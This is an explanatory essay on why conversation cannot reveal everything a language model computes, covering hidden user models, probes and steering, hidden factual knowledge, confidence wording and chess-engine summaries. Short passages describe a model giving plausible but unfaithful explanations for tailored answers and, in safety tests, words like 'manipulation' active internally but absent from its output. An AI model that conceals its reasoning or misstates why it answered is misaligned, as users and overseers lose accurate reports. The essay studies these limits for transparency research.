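# The limits of conversation as an interface to AI systems: what a model cannot or will not put into words

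## What does it mean to treat conversation as a universal interface?

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by writing or talking to it in ordinary language. Its answers come from a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini see nothing of the model except what appears in the chat. They are using a dialogue interface, in which the user learns about an AI system only through conversational text or speech. Because users can ask a chatbot anything, including questions about the chatbot, they can easily assume that they can learn everything they need to know about it through conversation.

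*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts how Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard and a native speaker of Portuguese, tested ChatGPT's Portuguese in 2023 by asking it what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT suggested a suit and addressed her as a man. When she proposed a dress, it agreed and switched to addressing her as a woman. Slides from her later talk (Viégas, 2024) show that it did so with a feminine adjective. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing, but English speakers can use "you" for anyone. An English speaker could therefore have received the same advice without noticing that it rested on a guess about her gender.

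Viégas and her longtime collaborator Martin Wattenberg used the exchange as an example in an essay they wrote that spring, *The System Model and the User Model* (2023). They add that English speakers can bring out the same guess about gender by giving ChatGPT their name and asking for a short text about themselves, which forces it to pick "he" or "she". They caution that any program that had absorbed the statistics of its training text might make the same switch, even a giant table of which words tend to follow which. They guess that ChatGPT also has an internal representation of the user, with a gender feature that flipped at the mention of a dress. In a footnote, they leave it to readers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to check this guess.

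### The argument of the 2023 essay

The essay's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neural networks contain interpretable internal models, that is, representations of parts of the world that a person could make sense of.
2. The state of these internal models shapes what the network does.
3. A conversation with the network need not reveal that state.
4. So conversation alone is not enough to tell a user what they need to know about the system.

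Viégas and Wattenberg expect two internal models to matter in almost every application. The user model is the network's representation of the person it is talking to, and may include an age, a nationality, or a judgement of that person. The system model is the network's representation of itself. It might include whether the text it is writing is fiction or a factual report, which would help a reader decide how far to trust that text. They chose the name "system model" over "self-model" to avoid suggesting consciousness.

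The conclusion also holds only if the hidden state matters to the user. The essay argues this from examples. A 53-year-old in London who asks for fashion advice would want to know if the answer is meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and a wrong assumption about age or country would do more harm with medical or legal questions. The essay therefore proposes putting a set of gauges beside the chat.

Viégas and Wattenberg support the first premise by noting that researchers who look inside networks for interpretable representations often find them. One team trained a network only on transcripts of Othello games and found an implicit representation of the board inside it. Viégas and Wattenberg grant that the opposite view, that a language model is a haphazard collection of statistics, is "certainly plausible". But even if a network were mostly memorised statistics, their argument would still hold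 for the few interpretable models it contained.

Viégas and Wattenberg called their 2023 argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) restates the argument but drops the warning that it is untested. It repeats almost word for word the central claim that a system may have information about its internals that it "cannot or will not express". In 2023 they speculated that ChatGPT has a model of gender in every language, and in 2025 they wrote that it "appears to have" one. Some new evidence had come in by then, but it was weaker than the new wording suggests because of how researchers read a network's internals.

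### The objection from expressiveness

Viégas and Wattenberg raise one objection themselves: "Isn't language itself infinitely expressive?" If any fact can go into a sentence, a chatbot would seem to need no second channel. They answer that people have language too, yet still learn a lot from a smile or the nervous drumming of fingers.

This reply is fairly weak, because a chatbot can't make gestures such as drumming its fingers. A stronger reply is that a language may be able to express something that a given speaker doesn't know or won't say. A patient who speaks perfect English can't report his blood pressure without a cuff, although "150 over 95" is easy to say. A poker player could easily name her cards but chooses not to. In the Portuguese case, "I am assuming you are a man" is an ordinary sentence in any language, but ChatGPT did not write it. So even if language can express everything,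 that does not support premise 3.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. In English most tokens are roughly words, while tokens in other languages are smaller. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

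The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds the results of its own computation. The list as it stands at one token and one layer is called an activation. At the first layer it encodes little more than which token is in that position. By the last layer it has become something from which a prediction can be read directly. The network multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score *s* for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

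p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The probability of token *i* is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so the probabilities add up to one.

Jurafsky and Martin show how a language model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, which gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A chatbot writes a whole answer this way, one token at a time. It answers questions because answers are probable continuations of questions in its training text. Developers then strengthen this tendency by training the model on many instructions paired with good responses.

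Two consequences bear on the essay's third premise. First, each run of the network computes activations across all its layers, but the user receives only a single token from it. Second, a question about the model goes through the same loop as a question about Darwin. If a user asks "How sure are you?" or "Why did you recommend that?", the reply is again a sequence of sampled tokens. Such a reply is a verbal report, which means anything a model says about its own knowledge, reasons, confidence or internal state. The report may well be accurate, but no step in the sampling procedure compares it with the activations it is supposed to describe.

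### Reasoning text, probes and steering

Many current models write a long text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes its purpose as breaking down the prompt and considering several approaches to a response. As the software developer Armin Ronacher points out, the chain of thought is ordinary text from the same sampling loop as the answer. The model produces a special marker, then its reasoning, then another marker and the final answer, and software sends the reasoning to a separate stream. A chain of thought therefore gives an observer more of the model's words but does not show its activations, even though it can look like a recording of the model's internal computation.

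Researchers study activations directly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one property from a model's activations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) uses probes on three openly available models, with a separate logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) for each of 13 user attributes. If a probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the attribute.

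That inference is weaker than it looks, because the information may have been lying in plain sight in the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is what a classifier can predict from simple features of the input, without the model. The ceiling is what the full input could support at best. What counts is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

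(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to the evidence that had come in since the 2023 essay. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu, DePodesta and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version of the gauges, which uses probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat model, Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. A classifier that saw only short runs of characters or words from the conversations, without activations, reached 92 to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so the probes had almost no room to outperform the text classifier. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out a user model. The evidence from Othello is stronger. A simple probe that reads each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty"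 is right 99% of the time, compared with 81% for a classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores the flipping of discs during play. The first premise is thus well supported for a small network trained on a board game, but these probes leave it open for the user model in a chatbot.

A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. One common method computes a direction *v* by taking the average activation for one class of user, such as older adults, and subtracting the average for another, such as adolescents. The experimenter then replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If the answers change accordingly, the direction affects them.

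Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment of this type that comes close to the Portuguese exchange. They wrote matched conversations with and without hints of the user's identity, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or teenage slang, but the user never stated that identity. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations in all five models tested, while hints that the user was white shifted them in none. The more the hints changed a model's activations relative to the neutral conversation, the more its recommendations tended to shift, with correlations of up to 0.87, though the link was weak or absent where the recommendations barely moved. Removing the relevant direction from the activations of three of the models could suppress the shift, often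 more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. How well this removed one identity's influence without affecting another's varied a lot by model and attribute. These results still directly support the second premise, and nothing in the conversations told the user that the recommendations were being tailored.

Suppose one of those users had asked the chatbot why it chose these five films, and it had replied that they are popular and well reviewed. That explanation is plausible because it sounds right and fits the list. A faithful explanation is one that matches the process that produced the answer. If the mention of Kwanzaa changed the list, an explanation that omits it is unfaithful. The user can't tell this from the wording, but an experimenter could find out by running the conversation again without the mention of Kwanzaa and comparing the lists.

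### Four reasons why information may not reach the user

The obvious remedy for Viégas's problem would have been to ask ChatGPT whether it took her for a man. Anyone who thinks of that question can ask it in English or Portuguese, but asking can fail for four different reasons.

Some of what a model represents internally may have no equivalent in words. Jurafsky and Martin print the internal representation of a word as a list of 50 numbers, beginning 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. A chatbot could recite such a list, but the user would learn nothing from it. Naming words with similar representations helps a little, since "sweet" lies close to "honey" and "candy", but this gives only a word's approximate position, and the model computes with the exact one.

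A model may also fail to report information that ordinary words could express, because it has no access to that information when it composes a report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, splits a model's representation of a concept into a small part aligned with words the model might say, which held 6 to 7% of the variation, and a large remainder. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and to name it. When they swapped in another item through the small part, that item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made the same swap through the remainder. Most of what the model represented about the concept had hardly any influence on what it reported. The researchers consider their method for finding the small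 part approximate, so the exact proportions may change with a better one.

In a third kind of case, the model has access to the information and the words to express it, but leaves it out of its answer. During safety tests, the Anthropic team found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" active in the reportable part of a model's activations when they were not explicit in its output. A missing word alone does not show that the model was concealing something, since no answer can mention everything.

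The last reason is that the developer's interface may remove text the model wrote. Anthropic's developer documentation says that the reasoning shown to users of its Claude models is "never the raw chain of thought". Users get a summary, or nothing if the display is set to "omitted", along with the full text in encrypted form. Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide gives the reason as "preventing misuse". OpenAI publishes some models that anyone can run on their own machines with the reasoning visible, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models it hosts will not offer this for now. The phrase "cannot or will not express" does not cover such cases, because the model has expressed the information and a company has decided who may read it. That decision can also change from one product to the next. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*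 (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary.

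## What do models know that their answers leave out?

When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, its model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it and failed to produce it. The user sees the same wrong answer either way. Hidden knowledge is information that researchers can recover from a model's activations but that does not appear in its answers. Researchers can look for it most easily with factual questions, because they can check each answer against a reference.

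### A score for factual knowledge

Most tests of factual knowledge ask a question once and mark the answer right or wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead collected many plausible answers to the same question and used a scoring method to give each answer a number. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one. Their knowledge score K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher number:

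K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose a question has 4 correct answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and 5 wrong ones. That makes 20 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so random guessing would get about 0.50. If the model's output probabilities rank 12 pairs correctly, K is 0.60. If a probe on the model's activations ranks 17 correctly, K is 0.85. The probe's score is about 42% higher, and this relative gap is the measure of hidden knowledge.

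Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three scores based on output probabilities. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second corrects this for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of a yes. They claim hidden knowledge only if the probe beats all three. They also trained the probe on separate questions so it could not memorise the facts in the test.

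One question they put to Gemma, a model from Google, was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores, leaving out the variant that corrects for length:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
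| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would most likely have answered "BMW". When asked to check answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same high score. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half and scored "Volvo" and "BMW Group" almost the same. K depends only on the order of the answers, so it can be perfect even when a correct answer scores only slightly above a wrong one.

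The full study used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). Each model gave 1,000 answers to each of roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four types of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because the model was fairly good at checking answers, including ones it was unlikely to write.

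For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the reference answer was missing from the sample, the researchers added it. For 9% of the questions, the probe then ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. A user could therefore ask one of these questions hundreds of times and never see the answer that the probe would rank first.

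Gekhman and colleagues also found that asking the models to rate answers numerically, on scales such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 100, worked poorly. These ratings are verbal reports, and of the measures discussed here, only they could be obtained by an ordinary user just by asking.

The models' most likely answer was right for 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the missing reference answers to the samples raised it to 32.0%. Even then, the probe did not rank a correct answer first for about two thirds of the questions. The models left out some facts they had stored, but they also lacked a great many others.

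### Recall in larger and newer models

Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were small even in 2025, but *Revealing economic facts* (2025) extends the finding to models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. It reports that a simple linear model, trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values, often gave more accurate estimates of economic statistics than the language model's written answers. The advantage was clearest for less common statistics.

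Outside researchers cannot probe the strongest commercial models, because the companies keep the networks private. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore looked for a similar gap in behaviour alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models each fact's original passage, cut off just before the fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two of these questions followed the order of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

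GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models when the study began, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without a chain of thought, the strongest models failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts. With one, they still failed to recall 11 to 12%. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

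Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but all four to count as knowing it. The results on reverse questions are harder to explain that way. Almost all the models had more trouble producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones. But reverse questions were no harder when the correct answer appeared in a multiple-choice list, so the models could recognise connections that they often failed to produce.

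Reasoning helps models answer even questions that need no working out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in three models and drew up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose, and it nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers took related facts from the chain of thought, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and gave the list back to the model with reasoning switched off. The list alone recovered most of the improvement. However, when the model recalled false facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false.

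Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall of some apparently hidden knowledge depends on context, so the right prompt could bring it out. This weakens the claim that a model "cannot" express such facts. The 1,000 failed attempts in the 2025 study all used the same question and instructions, and a different prompt might have succeeded. But a user who wants a missing fact seldom has the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. The user also gets no sign that the first answer was a failure of recall and that it would be worth trying again.

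### Does the model use what a probe finds?

If a model never uses the information a probe finds in its activations, it seems wrong to say the model knows it. Similarly, a botanist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't know how much it rained.

Before asking whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to rule out that the probe learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels from the same activations. Because the labels are meaningless, a probe that predicts them well must be memorising them. The researcher then subtracts the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task. If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, the 95% is little evidence about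 the model. A large difference shows that the activations made the real task easy, but not that the model uses the information the probe found in them.

Control tasks also don't detect when a probe relies on information already visible in the text, so Garg compares probes with a classifier that sees only the input. *Inside-Out* used output probabilities for its comparison instead, which leaves some room for doubt. A classifier trained on other questions could not learn who makes the B58, but it might learn that answers sharing a word with the question are often right, which would favour "Volvo Buses".

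Two later studies found that probes add little once such clues are accounted for. In small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions based on features of the prompt, such as the question's category. The probes were at most about 3 percentage points better at predicting whether an answer would be correct, a difference within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to all the information available from the model's output. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this improved error detection by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task and 0.03 to 0.06 on another. The first task left little room for improvement because most errors could already be detected from the name the model had produced.

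These results are compatible with the 40% gap because they measure something different. Predicting errors across many questions mostly means telling hard questions from easy ones, and a question's wording reveals a lot about its difficulty. K compares answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't affect it. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every successful probe reveals what the model knows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, and the model need not represent correctness at all.

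Besides steering, researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the answer gets worse. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) tested this by asking a model which continent a country is in and varying the form of the reply. For Kenya, the model had to write "Africa", "African" or an arbitrary code such as "dax". Deleting the part of the activations that linked Kenya to Africa affected the answer more than random changes did in the later layers. A change worked out for the continent names also carried over to the adjectives, but not to the arbitrary codes. This suggests that the model draws on one stored fact for both the names and the adjectives.

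Steering is a slightly different test. If adding a direction makes a model answer correctly, the network can act on that information, but it may not do so in normal use. Kenneth Li led a 2023 study with Viégas, Wattenberg and others that tried this with truthfulness. They located the components most closely connected with it and intervened on them to get more truthful answers.

The objection applies differently to hidden knowledge, because the researchers are reporting that the model fails to use the information in its answer. They still need to show that the model could have used it. The Kenya experiment shows that models rely on facts that they do express, while *Inside-Out* uses probes and includes no steering. The evidence is therefore weaker for the strict claim that a model knows an answer it never writes than for the finding that its activations rank answers better than its outputs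 do.

### Information lost at the last step

Some of the information missing from a model's answers almost reaches the user. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, but the model answered yes to all 1,200.

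A probe on its activations told valid from invalid conclusions very well. If one takes a valid and an invalid conclusion at random, the probe ranked the valid one higher 96% of the time. But the researchers got 89% without any probe, from the score that the model gave to "YES" minus the score it gave to "NO":

m = s(YES) − s(NO)

The model answers yes whenever *m* is above zero. *m* was above zero for every problem, but higher for the valid conclusions. Raising the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other problems increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because they shifted the scores so that about half fell on each side of zero. In a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached 99% accuracy and the output scores reached 98%, so a probe could add very little.

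Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They have shown this for artificial logic problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It may not hold for facts, where the probe in *Inside-Out* beat the output probabilities. Whether the knowledge is in the probabilities or only in the activations matters less to a chatbot user than to a researcher, because the user sees neither. A user of the 0.6-billion-parameter model would just see "YES" 1,200 times. The distinction does affect how the problem can be fixed, since a developer can read output probabilities without training a probe.

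A model's statements can also differ from its internal judgement for other reasons. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one kind of probe to predict whether a mathematical problem can be solved and another to predict whether the model will say that it can. The two kinds relied on different directions in the model's activations, and it was easier to predict from the activations what the model would say than whether the problem could be solved.

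### Confidence that the user does not see

Output probabilities also indicate a model's confidence in its answer. A chat normally leaves them out, so users have to judge that confidence from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well users do this. In UC Irvine's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers, who works at the university, describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

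The experiments had 301 participants in the United States and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to its answer, or to the judgement that its answer was true, and then had the model explain the answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

To compare people with models, the researchers paired every correct answer with every wrong one and counted how often the correct one had received more confidence. This measure works like K, except that the two answers come from different questions. The models' probabilities favoured the correct answer in 75 to 78% of pairs, and the participants' confidence did in 59 to 60%. Guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also trusted the answers too much overall. Most of them did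 not know the subjects well, so they had little except the explanation to judge by.

Longer explanations made people trust a model's answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with bare statements least. They favoured the correct answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations, compared with 57% of pairs with bare statements.

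People's confidence fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's probability, to simulate a chatbot that words its answers according to its confidence. In these ratings, people judged the model more accurately overall and were better at picking out its errors. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. The experiment supports the reply to the objection from expressiveness: ordinary English could express the model's confidence, but the default explanations did not.

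### Making the wording match the confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that a model's wording should reflect its own uncertainty. For example, if a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, it should say something like "I'm not sure, but I think...". They found that the models of the time were poor at this.

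Their measure, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) writes it, compares two numbers for each of the *L* sentences in an answer:

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

Here dec(*s*) is how decisive the sentence sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, and conf(*s*) is the model's internal confidence in it. Researchers commonly estimate that confidence by sampling more answers from the model and checking how often they contradict the sentence. Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first sounds certain (1.0), but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6. The second is hedged to match the model's confidence exactly. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2, so F is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

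A model that always sounds certain can get a high F if it happens to be confident most of the time. Researchers therefore often group the answers by confidence and average the scores across the groups. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that on this adjusted scale, 1 means that wording and confidence match perfectly, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. That work trains models to choose hedges using psychologists' findings on what probabilities people attach to those hedges. *MetaFaith* (2025) tests how far changing the prompt can achieve the same thing.

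The problem was still open in 2026. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call the early results from prompting, training and steering promising, and note that models express their confidence better when they reason before answering. They also explain why confidence alone will not remove errors. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. They also simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a confidence signal of typical quality. Cutting its errors to 5% by refusing doubtful questions would also discard 52% of its correct answers.

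They doubt that a better probe would solve this, because it would need a signal of truth that works for every obscure fact. Matching a model's words to its internal confidence is an easier goal, because everything needed for that is inside the model, whereas the truth about the world is not. "I am confident" should then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, whether or not the answer is true. But a confidently wrong model would still sound confident, so a user would have no warning.

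Yona and colleagues point out that training might also teach a model to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, without drawing on its own confidence. Its hedges could then match its confidence on a test of common and rare facts, but it would still hedge on a rare fact it knows well.

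## Are words enough to carry what a model computes?

A model's confidence in an answer can be expressed in a few words of English, but some of what it computes may be impossible to put into words. Text may be too narrow a channel for what an activation contains, or human languages may lack words for the concepts a network uses. If either is true, even a model with full access to its own activations and no reason to hold anything back could not tell its user everything it computes.

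### The bandwidth argument

In a large model whose activations each consist of 8,192 16-bit numbers, one activation takes up 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits. If the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, each token it writes conveys at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. At each step, a single layer therefore holds about 7,700 times as many bits as the reader receives. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives the same calculation for activations of 2,560 numbers, with a gap of about 2,700 times. Researchers cite this gap as a reason to build models that reason in activations without writing text.

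*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes what a model discards when it turns an activation into a token. The activation may represent several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which is right, but the token shows only the one chosen. For example, someone who reads "So long and thanks for all" can't tell that "the" had a probability of 0.33 of being the next word.

### Why the ratio overstates the loss

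The 131,072 bits measure how much memory an activation takes up, which can be far more than the information it contains. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this:

capacity = d_eff × log₂ B

Here d_eff is the number of coordinates the network can effectively use, and B is the number of values it can distinguish in each. If only 1,000 of the 8,192 numbers vary independently, and the network can distinguish 16 values of each, the capacity is 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 bits, or about 235 tokens of text. Nobody knows the right figures for a large model, so *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents its version of the comparison as an upper bound. The 17 bits per token are also an upper bound, since a token the reader could have predicted conveys less.

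Another limit doesn't depend on these guesses. A network computes its activations from the text it has read so far, so an activation can't contain more information than that text. At 17 bits per token, a 20-token question contains at most 340 bits, and so does the activation at its last token. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used 262,144 passages to estimate the information content of activations in a small Llama model. In each layer, the estimate rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off.

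That limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because users already have their own question and want to know what the network worked out from it. A chess position fits on one line of text, yet most people could not tell from it who is winning. Counting the bits in the position doesn't measure how much work it takes to find out.

A model can also write more than one token, and about 7,700 would be enough to spell out the whole activation exactly, although nobody would understand the result. Most questions need only a tiny part of the information in the activation. Viégas wanted to know whether ChatGPT took her for a man, and the answer is a single bit. Bandwidth therefore doesn't stop a model from answering a specific question. It matters more when someone has to decide what to put in a summary before knowing what the reader will need.

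### What a summary of a chess engine leaves out

Chess engines are a good test of such summaries because they play better than any human but produce no language. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected a language model, Qwen3-14B, to Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays chess. In one version, each query to the engine returned about 150 tokens of text listing its top moves with their probabilities and evaluations. In the other, the language model received the same kind of text plus 32 "state tokens", which a small trained network computed from the engine's activations near its last layer. Both versions used the same language model, training data and training method.

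| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the move a player of a given rating made | % correct | 45 | 53 |
| The same for grandmasters, players short of time and uneven matches | % correct | 39 | 49 |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting players found them | rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a single move | word overlap with human explanations | 33.2 | 45.8 |
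| Comment on a whole game | rating by GPT-4o, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings match, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The difference was smallest where a list of good moves already comes close to the answer, and largest for how interesting a puzzle is, as measured by players' votes on the chess site Lichess. With text alone, the model's ranking was almost unrelated to those votes. Using a larger language model did not make up for the missing state. The 14-billion-parameter model with text alone scored 0.08 on this task, while a 4-billion-parameter model with the state tokens scored 0.38.

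To check whether the 32 extra tokens helped just by giving the model more room to compute, the researchers filled the same slots with a plain encoding of the board, and the score for interest stayed at 0.08. Shuffling the engine's state tokens also removed most of the benefit. More fluent wording didn't help much. The commentary scored 0.39 when GPT-5 rewrote a fixed template of engine statistics as natural prose.

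The experiment shows what one text summary of the engine's output lost, which is a narrower result than S I and colleagues' conclusion that putting that output into words is a "structural bottleneck". Training adjusted the state tokens to the tasks, but the format of the text was fixed in advance, and the summary listed moves and evaluations however the language model queried the engine. A better summary might have lost less. The engine also does not seem to contain a ready-made judgement of how interesting a puzzle is that the text left out, because a small predictor trained directly on the engine's activations could not rank the puzzles either. The language model apparently had to combine the engine's state with other things it had learned.

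Twelve skilled players also compared commentaries from the two versions, and 72% of their 180 judgements favoured the one with access to the engine's state. That version's lead was larger for strategic insight than for factual accuracy. The text summary thus conveyed basic facts about the position better than the reasons why a move was strong. But the commentary the players preferred was also written in English, so words could express the extra insight once the language model had it.

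Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to the layers of a Leela network and trained it to explain its moves. Over seven rounds of training, the model analysed the positions its candidate moves would lead to, combined these analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learned to write that explanation directly. Its recommended moves give it an estimated rating of 2697, compared with 2730 for a median grandmaster on Lichess and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of the moves shows that the advice is good, but the explanations could still be plausible without being faithful.

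Words can also convey a plan of action well. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, took an engine's best moves in 100 puzzles, including its answers to several possible replies, and had OpenAI's o3 describe them in prose. o3 then played the puzzles, and an engine estimated o3's chance of winning from the final position. That chance averaged 0.622 without help, 0.813 with the description and 0.851 with the engine's full tree of moves, so the description gave 83% of the tree's benefit. After o3 criticised and revised its descriptions, they worked as well as the tree, but when a weaker model revised its own descriptions, they got worse.

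Thirty university students also benefited on a different set of puzzles. Their average score rose from 0.437 to 0.513 with o3's descriptions and to 0.531 with descriptions from a chess manual. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. Cui and colleagues call verbalisation "beneficial but lossy".

In the same experiment, giving o3 only the names of the relevant chess concepts, such as "fork", did not help at all. A player who hears that a position contains a fork still has to find it. So even when a concept has a name, the listener may need more than the name.

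### Concepts without a word

A fork is a human concept, but networks may also form concepts that people have never named. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that the move followed a general pattern that people have yet to understand, and they propose that researchers coin new words for such concepts.

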